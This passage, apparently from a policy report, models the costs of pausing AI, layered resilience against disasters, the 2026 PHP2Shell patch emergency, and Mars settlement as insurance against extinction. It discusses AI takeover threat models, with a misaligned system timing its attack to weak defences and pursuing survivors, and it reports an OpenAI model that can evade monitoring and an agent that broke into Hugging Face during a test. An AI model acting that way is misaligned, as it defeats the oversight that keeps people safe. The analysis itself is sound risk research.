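| 1% | 8 years | none |

The impersonal view usually favours a much longer pause, but it can favour an immediate launch if the world is already very dangerous and safety research is slow. If existential risks other than AI total 1% a year, humanity has only about a 37% chance of surviving the next century even without AI. Few published estimates put those risks as high as 1% a year.

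The 300-year wait assumes that safety research keeps progressing throughout, without more capable systems to study. If progress stopped after ten years, the remaining 290 would add risk without making AI safer. The rate of safety progress during a pause is therefore one of the most important numbers in the debate. It also matters whether the other risks would stay constant during a pause, since existing AI systems could help someone build a pathogen.

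### How much growth is worth the risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how long society should use a technology that makes people richer but might kill them. In his model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. Society can stop using AI at any time, which ends the danger but keeps consumption at the level it has reached.

The best time to stop is when another year's growth is no longer worth another year's risk. In the model, this happens when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that is 10. Jones starts the value at 6, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra purchase means less to them.

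How fast the value of life rises with consumption depends on risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, the value of life reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times as high, so society should use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk of extinction is about 4%. Economists often use values in this range, so their usual models can justify very different policies.

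Jones also considers an extreme case in which AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich, with a one-time risk of extinction at the start. At a risk aversion of 1, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. The limit falls to about 7% at a risk aversion of 2 and under 3% at 3, because people in rich countries are already fairly close to the best life that consumption can provide.

Longer lives change this result much more than greater wealth does. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk rises to about 30% at a risk aversion of 2 and about 27% at 3. This is because in the model, additional consumption adds less and less to a life, while additional years keep their full value apart from a small discount for time. Medical benefits therefore support a gamble that economic growth alone would not justify. If narrower AI tools could halve death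 rates without the danger of a superintelligence, the case for the gamble would mostly disappear.

### Why standing still is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reject the assumption in Jones's model that stopping is perfectly safe. They argue that if any dangerous technology already exists, a society that stops developing technology remains exposed to it. The growth rate that minimises existential risk is then usually above zero and may well be high.

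Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* sets out the argument in a model where the yearly risk, $\delta$, depends on the level of technology, $A$. The total risk over all time is

$$\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Here $\dot A$ is the speed at which technology advances. The right-hand side divides the risk at each level of technology by the speed at that level, then adds up the results. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every dangerous stage, and so halves the total. Stopping makes the total infinite. If technology froze at a level with a 0.1% risk a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1-in-20,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

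Speed helps only if a safer stage lies ahead. The second part of the model gives a reason to expect one. It reworks Aschenbrenner's earlier argument that risk rises and then falls as societies get richer, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve and have also proposed for pollution. This version answers Thorstad's objection about the source of the risk by having better technology raise the danger directly, while a good enough policy response can still lower it.

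However, the benefit of hurrying can be small. In a numerical example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let society skip ten years of progress when existential risk is about 0.1% a year. This raises its chance of long-term survival by only 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. A one-off risk of just over 1% from skipping ahead would cancel the gain.

### When the danger is the arrival of AI

Much of the danger from superintelligence is probably a transition risk. The draft models this by making yearly risk depend on the speed of progress. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, building them sooner doesn't change the total risk, but if rushing makes each one more dangerous because safety researchers have less time, faster progress raises the total. Never building the dangerous technology would avoid its transition risk.

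The December 2025 version, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), combines both kinds of risk. Slower growth can then be safer than very fast growth, but zero growth is never the safest choice as long as any state risk remains. The argument against zero growth is sound over an infinite future, in which even a tiny yearly risk ends in catastrophe, but it is much weaker over a few centuries. At a state risk of 0.001% a year, standing still for 1,000 years carries about a 1% risk of catastrophe, far less than a 20% transition risk.

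How long speed takes to pay off also matters. *Book Review*, a discussion of the argument, uses the example of a 0.2% yearly risk of nuclear war that growth first raises to 0.8% and later lowers to 0.05%. If the high-risk period lasts 20 years, growth lowers the total risk only after a century. If growth also carries a one-off 10% risk from AI, this takes about 170 years. A comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* adds that if society's risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high, it may be better for society to stay where it is.

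The results are an even weaker argument against pausing AI alone, because they concern speeding up or slowing down all technology together. A government could hold back superintelligence while supporting vaccines, disease monitoring and better defences against hackers. In the model, that could easily be safer than speeding up all technology or letting it all stagnate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner support well-targeted safety measures that slow general progress only a little. Such targeting is harder for AI than for most technologies, since the same AI systems increasingly help with research in every field.

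They also warn that their results about wealth assume good policy. The previous section gave reasons to think that governments and companies spend much too little on safety, even by the standards of people now alive. If that continues, growth may bring the dangerous technology sooner without the caution that wealth is supposed to bring. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* accepts that stagnation has serious risks but leaves open whether it is safer to speed up, to favour defensive technologies or to stop AI development. The theory can't do much more to settle that question without estimates of the particular risks.

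### Learning before harm becomes irreversible

Waiting can make AI safer, and it can also help people find out whether AI is dangerous at all. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), firms in many sectors choose between an old technology and a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will cause serious damage. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

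When adopting a technology is irreversible, society has a reason to start slowly. Each year without a disaster is some evidence that the technology is safe, so adoption should speed up as confidence grows. Society may need to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth also means that society has more to lose from being stuck with it. Unregulated firms will adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. A single rule for all sectors helps but generally cannot fully correct this, because the danger varies by use.

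This supports gradual release more clearly than a ban, because a technology that nobody uses provides little evidence. It applies well to AI in hospitals, banks or power grids, where regulators can learn what to fix from early problems. It applies poorly to a superintelligence with hidden goals, because years of good behaviour could increase everyone's confidence without reducing the danger.

### The models side by side

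| Model | Whose welfare counts | What waiting buys | What waiting costs | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | People now alive | A safer launch, especially once the system exists | Deaths before the launch and a later start to better lives | Reach the capability quickly, then usually pause for months or a few years |
| Binder | All generations, through humanity's chance of survival | A safer launch | The chance that another catastrophe comes first | Often wait decades, but launch soon if other risks are high and safety progress is slow |
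| Jones | Society as a whole, through a utilitarian planner | An end to the yearly risk from AI | Lost growth and longer lives | Stop early if extra consumption soon loses its value, but accept much more risk if AI greatly extends life |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, state risk | All generations, through humanity's chance of survival | Nothing, if all technology slows together | More time in dangerous conditions | Speed up technology in general |
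| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, with transition risk | All generations, through humanity's chance of survival | Safer steps, if rushing makes them more dangerous | More time exposed to existing dangers | Keep advancing, but perhaps at a limited speed |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Society as a whole, with the future discounted | Evidence about harm while society can still change course | Lost productivity | Adopt slowly at first, with different rules for different sectors |

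## Preparing society to withstand and recover from AI disasters

Advanced AI will carry some risk whenever people choose to launch it, so part of the safety budget could go towards limiting the damage from a disaster and helping survivors recover.

### Three layers of defence

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three layers of defence that a danger must get through to kill everyone. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, and response stops it from becoming global. Resilience, in their narrow sense, keeps a global catastrophe from killing the last survivors or making recovery impossible. Most writers on AI policy use "resilience" more broadly to mean the capacity to absorb a disaster, keep essential functions going and recover. This broader sense includes much of what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call response.

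The chance of extinction from a given danger is then

$$p = c \times g \times e$$

where $c$ is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, $g$ the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and $e$ the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a serious outbreak of an engineered pathogen, a 20% chance that such an outbreak goes on to kill billions, and a 5% chance that the survivors then die out. The risk of extinction is $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.05$, or 1 in 1,000.

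Halving any of the three cuts this to 1 in 2,000, and halving all three cuts it to 1 in 8,000. Planners should therefore ask which chance they can halve most cheaply. Percentage points are a misleading measure, because in this example a point off $e$ reduces the risk four times as much as a point off $g$. The first improvements to any layer tend to be the cheapest, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading a large budget over all three. They make an exception for layers that are almost certain to fail. For example, if a large asteroid hits the Earth, hardly anything can stop the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food.

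The rule of halving assumes that only extinction matters. In the example, 99% of serious outbreaks do not cause extinction. Halving $c$ also prevents half of these outbreaks, whereas halving $e$ helps only after billions have died. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive should put more into the first two layers.

### When the threat can plan

The formula is exact for any danger, provided that $g$ and $e$ are the chances of failure given that the earlier layers have already failed. It is a mistake to estimate each layer on its own, or to assume that strengthening one leaves the others unchanged. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model such interactions. Some are mundane, such as a power cut that stops officials from reading their plan for power cuts because it is stored only on a computer.

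An intelligent adversary causes a much bigger problem. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for a danger in which an agent, human or machine, deliberately tries to reach everybody. Such an agent can anticipate people's survival plans and prepare for them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned AI system tries to take over, and planners borrow the other two figures from the pandemic example. They would again get a risk of 1 in 1,000. But a virus spreads whether or not hospitals are ready, while a capable AI system could wait until they were not. If it acts only when it expects to succeed, and each remaining layer then fails nine times in ten, the risk is 8.1%, 81 times higher.

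Strong defences might also deter an attack. A system that expects to lose has less reason to try, so a better response layer could lower $c$ as well as $g$. The system might instead wait, or look for an undefended route. Human attackers can do the same on a smaller scale, for example by choosing a pathogen that existing vaccines do not cover.

### Which disasters preparation helps with

| Disaster | What limits the damage | What helps people recover | Value of preparation |
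|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on widely used software | Fast patching, firewalls, taking systems offline | Backups and spare equipment | High |
| Engineered pandemic | Early detection, respirators, clean indoor air, vaccines | Isolated communities, stocks of food and medicine | High, unless the pathogen spreads everywhere unnoticed |
| Failure of networks that depend on AI | Manual controls, separate systems | Local food and power, printed instructions | High |
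| Takeover attempt by an AI system of limited ability | Secure computers, staff who can shut down data centres | The same measures as for the attacks it uses | Moderate |
| Takeover by a superintelligence | Little that anyone has identified | Little, because it could pursue survivors | Low |
| Permanent autocracy or gradual disempowerment | Divided power, people in key jobs | Ways to reverse earlier decisions | Low for stockpiles and refuges |

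A bunker is less likely to protect people from a superintelligence than from a virus, because a superintelligence could search for them using supply records and satellite images, with no deadline. It could also kill survivors without searching for them, as a side effect of covering the land with factories or changing the atmosphere for its own purposes. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that even Mars might not be safe. Any people a superintelligence left alone would have no way to regain control of the planet, so humanity would still have lost its potential.

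These arguments apply to a system that has already won, but the first AI system that attempts a takeover may be far weaker. It would still have to break into computers, obtain weapons or win people's cooperation, and well-patched software and protective equipment would make some of that harder. Preparation therefore raises the ability an AI system needs to win, and it would help people recover from a failed attempt. This is the best reason for someone worried mainly about misalignment to support preparation. The benefit is temporary, though, if AI systems keep improving faster than the defences.

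### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026, its developers had to fix two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The case shows how each stage of a response works when attackers and defenders may both be using AI.

Prevention had already failed. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem from an external audit. If a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody knew how to exploit this. The security team worked by consensus, and each of the several fixes it considered risked breaking other software or opening a new weakness. Work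 stalled and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

AI then made the danger clear. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The fix became the Foundation's top priority, and staff eventually worked on it around the clock. They released it on October 21, 71 days after the reports.

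They almost kept the flaws secret until the planned release on October 22. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on October 17, according to reports collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), and the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online on October 20. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (CrowdSec, 2026) describes how the security company CrowdSec had a firewall rule against the attack running the next morning, 3 hours and 47 minutes before the official fix. Such a rule blocks suspicious requests but doesn't repair the flaw. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, a cruder defence that works even when no patch exists.

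Mass exploitation did not follow, which CrowdSec attributed to the lack of any public attack code that worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. The firms that had working attacks kept them private. By October 25, CrowdSec had seen 1,187 internet addresses try the attack, with about 130 new ones a day and no sign of acceleration. The security practitioner Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoys but of no real breaches, and put this down to luck, since the flaws were very hard to exploit.

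Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The low number of attacks cannot settle that, because the emergency measures were meant to keep it low. The episode does not prove that society can patch faster than AI-assisted attackers can strike, because defenders had a head start of more than two months and the attack was difficult. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, and Sanabria points out that old routers, storage devices and office equipment use PHP too. The first fix was also incomplete. In November the project patched seven more critical flaws, including one left over from PHP2Shell, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

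Choosing a fix and getting people to install it took longer than finding the flaw. AI can speed up some of the repair work. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. But a patch for PHP has to work with thousands of other programs, and few people check it. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors. Between July and mid-October they published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps them sort the reports, but a person makes every decision. More reviewers and a rule for deciding between imperfect fixes might have helped more than another tool for finding bugs.

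### Detecting and blocking pathogens

Time matters even more in a pandemic, because protecting people takes longer than patching software. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows 128-fold in three weeks, so finding it three weeks earlier leaves less than 1% as many cases to contain.

Testing sewage is one way to detect a spreading pathogen. After doctors in New York State diagnosed a man with polio in July 2022, laboratories tested stored sewage and found the virus in samples taken before he fell ill. Nobody had been testing sewage there for polio before the diagnosis. An engineered pathogen would be harder to detect, since a laboratory may not know what to look for. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and watching for anything that grows exponentially avoids this problem but costs more.

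Protective equipment is better supported by evidence, though mostly for weaker equipment than a severe pandemic would require. Abaluck and colleagues ran a randomised trial of mask promotion in 600 Bangladeshi villages during the Covid-19 pandemic. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. The effect was modest, but the masks were cheap and most people still did not wear them properly. Tight-sealing reusable respirators filter far better, and US workplace regulators assume that they cut a wearer's exposure at least tenfold. Giving them to the people who run power, water and food supplies could keep a pandemic from causing society to collapse.

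Respirators and clean indoor air are also harder for an attacker to plan around. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen can try to make it evade a particular vaccine, but designing one that gets through a good filter is much harder. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience programme at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to the company. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he gives priority to defences of this kind, which work whatever the pathogen is.

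### Food, knowledge and refuges

If an AI-driven cyberattack or a war shut down industry worldwide, hunger could kill more people than the original disaster. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024) that yields of the main crops would fall by a third to a half once stocks of fertiliser, pesticide and fuel ran out. Mass starvation could still be avoided, because people eat only about 55% of the world's crop calories directly, and most of the rest feeds animals or becomes fuel. To prevent it, governments would have to redirect grain from animals to people and find ways to move it without the usual fuel.

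A nuclear war that filled the sky with soot would be worse. Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled a full-scale war between the United States and Russia and found that more than 5 billion people could starve. Seaweed may be one of the better substitute foods, since it grows quickly and tolerates low light. Jehn and colleagues (2024) simulated seaweed farms in tropical seas and found that, about a year after such a war, they could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food needs, counting seaweed used for feed and fuel. But nobody has expanded seaweed farming nearly that fast, and people can eat only a limited amount of it, so pilot farms would be worth building before anyone relies on the idea.

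Survivors would also need seeds and instructions. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, has already proved useful on a small scale. When the Syrian war cut researchers off from a seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew duplicates of its seeds from Svalbard in 2015, grew new seed in Lebanon and Morocco, and sent fresh copies back. Paper manuals on making fertiliser, medicines and simple machines would cost little, but nobody has tested whether a community with no specialists could follow them.

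Refuges protect people as well as supplies. In 1918 American Samoa closed its harbour to ships and had no deaths from the influenza pandemic, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. Isolation works against a disease that people carry, but it is less useful against other disasters. *No Place to Hide*, a review of which regions could best withstand various global catastrophes, found that no place is resilient to all of them. Australia did best, but even it would need trade and international cooperation. The qualities that help can also conflict. New Zealand is remote and grows much more food than it eats, but it closed its only oil refinery in 2022.

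Purpose-built shelters would go further. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention a proposal by the philosopher Karim Jebari for isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges with people living in them all the time. A permanent crew matters because a slow-spreading pathogen could infect people before they knew they should go inside. On the other hand, they also cite Nick Beckstead's argument that more shelters would add little, because submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing bunkers already provide some of the same protection. Beckstead is probably right about short disasters. A submarine crew can stay at sea for months, but it cannot wait out ten years of failed harvests or rebuild an economy. (Settlements on other planets would be a more distant kind of refuge.)

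### Would civilisation recover?

A collapse is existential only if survivors never rebuild, so the odds of recovery matter a great deal.

History gives some grounds for optimism. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but states, universities and trade survived. Some trams were running in Hiroshima three days after the atomic bomb, and the city regained its pre-war population in little more than a decade. Recovery took longer after the fall of the western Roman Empire. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to tens of thousands, and no European city reached a million again until London did around 1800.

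These cases are weak evidence about a global collapse. Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to help it, and other societies preserved much of what western Europe lost. After a worldwide disaster there might be no intact region to supply food, equipment or expertise.

Civilisation might recover even if 99% of people died. The 80 million survivors would still be more people than were alive during much of early civilisation, and they would have books, tools, domesticated crops and scrap metal. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors would reinvent it if they lost it. Reindustrialising is less certain, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. MacAskill thinks recovery is likely, but warns in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity is burning the easily reached coal that a second industrial revolution might need. Survivors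 could use charcoal, hydroelectric power and salvaged machinery instead, but nobody knows whether these would be enough.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say the chance of permanent loss is an open question, and that a society that recovered in a weaker form could succumb to a later danger. If AI caused the collapse and the dangerous systems stopped when the power grid failed, the survivors would also eventually face the same technology again, perhaps with worse institutions. If the systems were still running, the historical cases would hardly apply.

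*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, makes a case for preparation that does not depend on these guesses. It argues that a civilisation that avoids or copes well with smaller catastrophes will have more resources and better coordination to face one that could kill everyone. According to the review, it is unclear whether nuclear war or pandemics could cause extinction, but both are bad enough to justify strong prevention anyway.

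### Resilience instead of limits?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put resilience at the centre of AI policy. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to adapt, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves fast. They also think the best defences are usually outside the AI model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can catch the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote it. They think restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

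Bernardi and colleagues recommend a similar policy for a different reason in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). The cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling, so even a successful restriction on today's leading models will not prevent wider access to that ability for long. They divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For cyberattacks, these could be criminal penalties, patched software and working backups. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI developers, which can delay the spread of a dangerous ability while society prepares. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer". The 71 days PHP's developers had between the report and the patch were a small example.

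Buterin's version, "defensive acceleration", is to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone more power to attack or control others. His examples include air filtration, secure software and better tools for checking facts. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he also suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, in case humanity needs more time at a critical moment.

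Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that adapting to advanced AI cannot replace limits on it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that societies learn to handle dangerous technologies by surviving their failures, and that nobody would survive the first failure of a superintelligence. They want an international ban on building one.

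Much of this disagreement is about how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will have decades to adapt, adaptation can deal with most of the risk, and a ban would give up large benefits for little added safety. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI could replace the best human researchers in 2027, most of the measures in this section will not be ready, because sewage monitoring, new air filters in public buildings and replacements for old routers all take years. People who believe in resilience would then have more reason to support a limit on development, because it would allow time to build these defences.

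These views overlap on policy, since patched software and stocks of respirators are useful on all of them. But resilience cannot replace limits on AI for the threat that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. Anyone who would rely on resilience alone has to show that a superintelligence will not arrive soon or that people could keep control of one, and a better-prepared society is not evidence for either.

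### Who is paying

The largest philanthropic commitment comes from the OpenAI Foundation. Zaremba says its resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants within a few months of starting. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The Foundation plans to spend a combined $25 billion on resilience and medical research in the coming years, but has not said how it will divide the money between them. OpenAI put the Foundation's first-year spending at $1 billion or more, including money for jobs and community programmes.

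In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to the cyberdefence of essential services, starting in the United States, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The help includes AI tools, training and technical aid, so OpenAI may spend well under $1 billion in cash. OpenAI also offers a biology model to vetted developers and US government partners who work on pandemic preparedness, as described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

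| Programme | Sum |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, first resilience grants | over $130 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience and medical research together | $25 billion over several years |
| OpenAI, cyberdefence of essential services | $1 billion, partly in tools and training |
| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, prizes, 2023–2025 | $29.5 million |
| UK grants for systemic AI safety, announced in 2024 | £8.5 million |

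Government programmes specifically for AI resilience are small by comparison, although ordinary public health and cybersecurity budgets pay for much of the same work. For example, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funded the audit that led to the first sign of the PHP flaw. The Foundation's first resilience grants total about a third of 1% of what Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost in a year.

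### Do safety nets encourage risk-taking?

Preparation could backfire if it made people less careful. In the pandemic example, a refuge that halved $e$ would achieve nothing if it also made the outbreak twice as likely. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safer cars had led people to drive more dangerously, cancelling the benefit. But Cohen and Einav (2003) later studied American seat belt laws and found that the laws saved lives, with no significant evidence that drivers took more risks.

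Better public defences might make an AI company more willing to release a dangerous model because, unlike drivers, who are likely to be hurt in their own crashes, AI companies bear only part of the harm they cause. A company could cite stocks of respirators or faster software patching to justify releasing a risky model. The size of this effect is unknown.

The effect of preparation on AI companies' caution probably varies by measure. A refuge for a thousand people gives almost nobody at an AI company a better chance of surviving, so it should hardly affect how cautious they are, unless the decision-makers have places in it. Measures that protect the whole population are more likely to make companies less cautious, but they also prevent many deaths from natural pandemics and ordinary crime.

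The Straits Times reported the cyberdefence pledge alongside the launch of Astra, an OpenAI model that can sometimes evade human monitoring. Less than two months earlier, one of the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The Foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI, so it has more money to protect society when the company does well. The grants are no less useful to a hospital that needs better security, but OpenAI's position gives regulators a reason not to credit a developer for defences that other people would have to operate when they judge whether its model is safe enough to release.

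## Space settlement as insurance

Unlike a refuge on Earth, a settlement on another planet would not share an atmosphere with the disaster area. If the settlers could grow their own food, make their own air and replace their own machines, they could carry on after everyone on Earth had died.

*Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) puts the argument in terms of "pockets" of humanity. Extinction requires a disaster that reaches every pocket. Two pockets are independent if a catastrophe in one need not cause a catastrophe in the other, and pockets that are farther apart tend to be more independent. Spreading out should therefore make extinction much less likely, if most disasters stay in one pocket.

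The benefits of this insurance would go almost entirely to future generations. If everyone on Earth died, more than 99.98% of humanity would be dead even with a million survivors on Mars. Someone who counts only the interests of people now alive therefore has very little reason to pay for a settlement.

### Musk's two proposals

Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, has argued for years that a Mars colony would protect humanity from extinction. *The Economist* once called such fears "claptrap", arguing that neither diseases nor wars kill everybody. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, replies that a disaster can leave its survivors far more vulnerable to the next one.

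Musk now describes Mars as just a means to his real mission. In July 2026 he told *The Economist*'s editor that this mission had always been to preserve human consciousness into the far future, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026). AI has become an important part of the plan. He thinks superintelligent AI is inevitable, so he sees no point in trying to slow it down.

In an interview with *Tablet* magazine that December, Musk proposed archives of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. *Маск призвал защитить достижения цивилизации от глобальных катастроф* (Миронов, 2026) reports that he wanted to protect this knowledge from threats including natural disasters, a world war and loss of control over AI. The archives would be durable physical records, engraved in stone or something similar, according to Perfil's *El curioso plan de Elon Musk para guardar todo el saber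 humano* (2026). Musk fears a dark age like the one after the fall of Rome, but InfoVaticana's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he expects civilisation to rise again if a core of it survives.

An archive needs readers, so it is no protection against extinction. An archive on the Moon would not help much after a collapse either, because survivors who had forgotten how to build modern machines could not fly there to read it. Copies in mines, deserts and libraries on Earth would be cheaper and much easier to reach.

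### Local and common disasters

Let $c$ be the chance, over a century, of a disaster that reaches every settlement. Let $q$ be the chance that a given settlement dies out from a disaster of its own. With $N$ settlements, counting Earth as one, the risk of extinction is

$$c + (1-c)\,q^N$$

The value of a second settlement depends on how the risk divides between the two terms:

| | $c$ | $q$ | Earth alone | Earth and one settlement |
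|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly local risk | 2% | 3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Mostly common risk | 4% | 1% | 5.0% | 4.0% |

Humanity starts with almost the same risk in both cases, but the settlement removes more than half of it in the first and only a fifth in the second. A third settlement would barely reduce the risk further in either case, and no number of settlements can bring it below $c$. Before considering dangers that the two worlds share, the Practical Ethics post estimates that a second world would at least halve the total risk. With those dangers included, the estimate holds only if local risk is at least about as large as common risk.

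The formula overstates how much a Mars settlement would reduce the risk, because it assumes that the settlement would be as hard to wipe out as the population of Earth. *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (Gottlieb 2019) points out that settlers would depend on machines for breathable air, and that those machines can break. If the Mars settlement had a 50% chance of dying out during the century, the risk would fall only to 3.5% in the first case and 4.5% in the second.

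Asteroids and supervolcanoes, the usual examples of local disasters, contribute very little to $q$. The Practical Ethics post puts all natural extinction risk at no more than about one in a million a year, or 0.01% a century. Most of the case for settlement therefore has to come from dangers that people create. Engineered pandemics may be the best example, since the months-long flight to Mars works as a quarantine. A nuclear war on Earth would also be local, unless the settlers took part.

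### Which kind of disaster is AI?

The answer makes a large difference. Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, with AI accounting for about 1 in 10. Suppose that everything except AI is local and that a second settlement, as robust as Earth, already exists:

| How AI risk divides | Earth alone | Earth and one settlement |
|---|---|---|
| All common | 16.7% | 10.5% |
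| Half common, half local | 16.7% | 6.4% |
| All local | 16.7% | 2.8% |

These figures overstate the protection a settlement would give, because some of Ord's other risks are also shared by Earth and Mars, and some of his catastrophes are permanent losses that people survive. But the figures still show that someone who accepts Ord's view of the risks cannot judge a Mars settlement without deciding whether AI is a shared risk.

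Ord thought the risk from unaligned AI was "almost completely correlated" across planets, meaning that if it destroyed one it would probably destroy them all. A hostile AI system on Earth could send a signal to Mars in minutes, and the settlers would need computers to run their air supply. It could also send a machine. One reader of *Space settlement and the time of perils* pointed out that an automated probe is far easier to send than a colony, and that people on a hostile planet would be easier to kill than people on Earth. Current spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, so distance within the solar system would not provide much protection.

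The post itself argues that some settlements could escape. A message does harm only if somebody receives it, and groups that left Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, might cut off contact on purpose. The author thinks that if there were ten settlements in the solar system, there is a reasonable chance that at least some would do this and enforce it well. A misaligned AI would need a strange set of motives to hunt them down, and the settlers might see an attack coming long before it arrived.

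The argument about motives is the weakest part. As the same reader replied, an AI that wanted all available matter for computing would have as much reason to attack a colony on Pluto as an isolated tribe on Earth. People on Mars would suffocate without modern technology, which undermines the post's suggestion that some settlements might give it up, or fall back to Neolithic conditions, and survive for a long time. The post also describes settlers using their own superintelligence to keep the hostile one out, but if people knew how to build a superintelligence they could trust, Earth would probably have one too.

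AI can also cause local disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or the failure of AI-run power grids. An AI system strong enough to wreck Earth's industry but dependent on it would probably not reach Mars. So some AI risk belongs in $q$, but takeover by a superintelligence, the AI risk that worries people most, belongs almost entirely in $c$.

### A century against a decade

A space settlement can't serve as a refuge if disaster strikes before it is ready. Gottlieb cites research by Cannon and Britt (2019) on feeding a million people on Mars, and treats a hundred years as the minimum time needed to build a colony that could do it. To be self-sufficient, the settlers would also have to make medicines, computer chips and spare parts for the machines that supply their air.

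Nobody knows whether people can reliably have children in Martian gravity. *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* suggests that if they can't, settlers could use spinning stations in orbit that imitate Earth's gravity, which they would also have to build and maintain. If the settlement needed a breathable atmosphere, making one could take tens of thousands of years by the longest estimates. As a simple test of how close humanity is to settling space, a reader of the Practical Ethics post pointed out that no colony in Antarctica supports itself economically, even though the air there is breathable and the supplies come from the same planet.

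Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, reports that Musk predicted in July that AI would exceed human intelligence within five years and that humans would no longer be in charge within ten. The AI Futures Project forecasts even earlier dates. Even if Musk's ten years turned out to be fifty, people would lose control half a century before Gottlieb's earliest date for feeding a million people on Mars. On these forecasts, a self-sufficient Mars would come too late to insure against the arrival of superintelligence.

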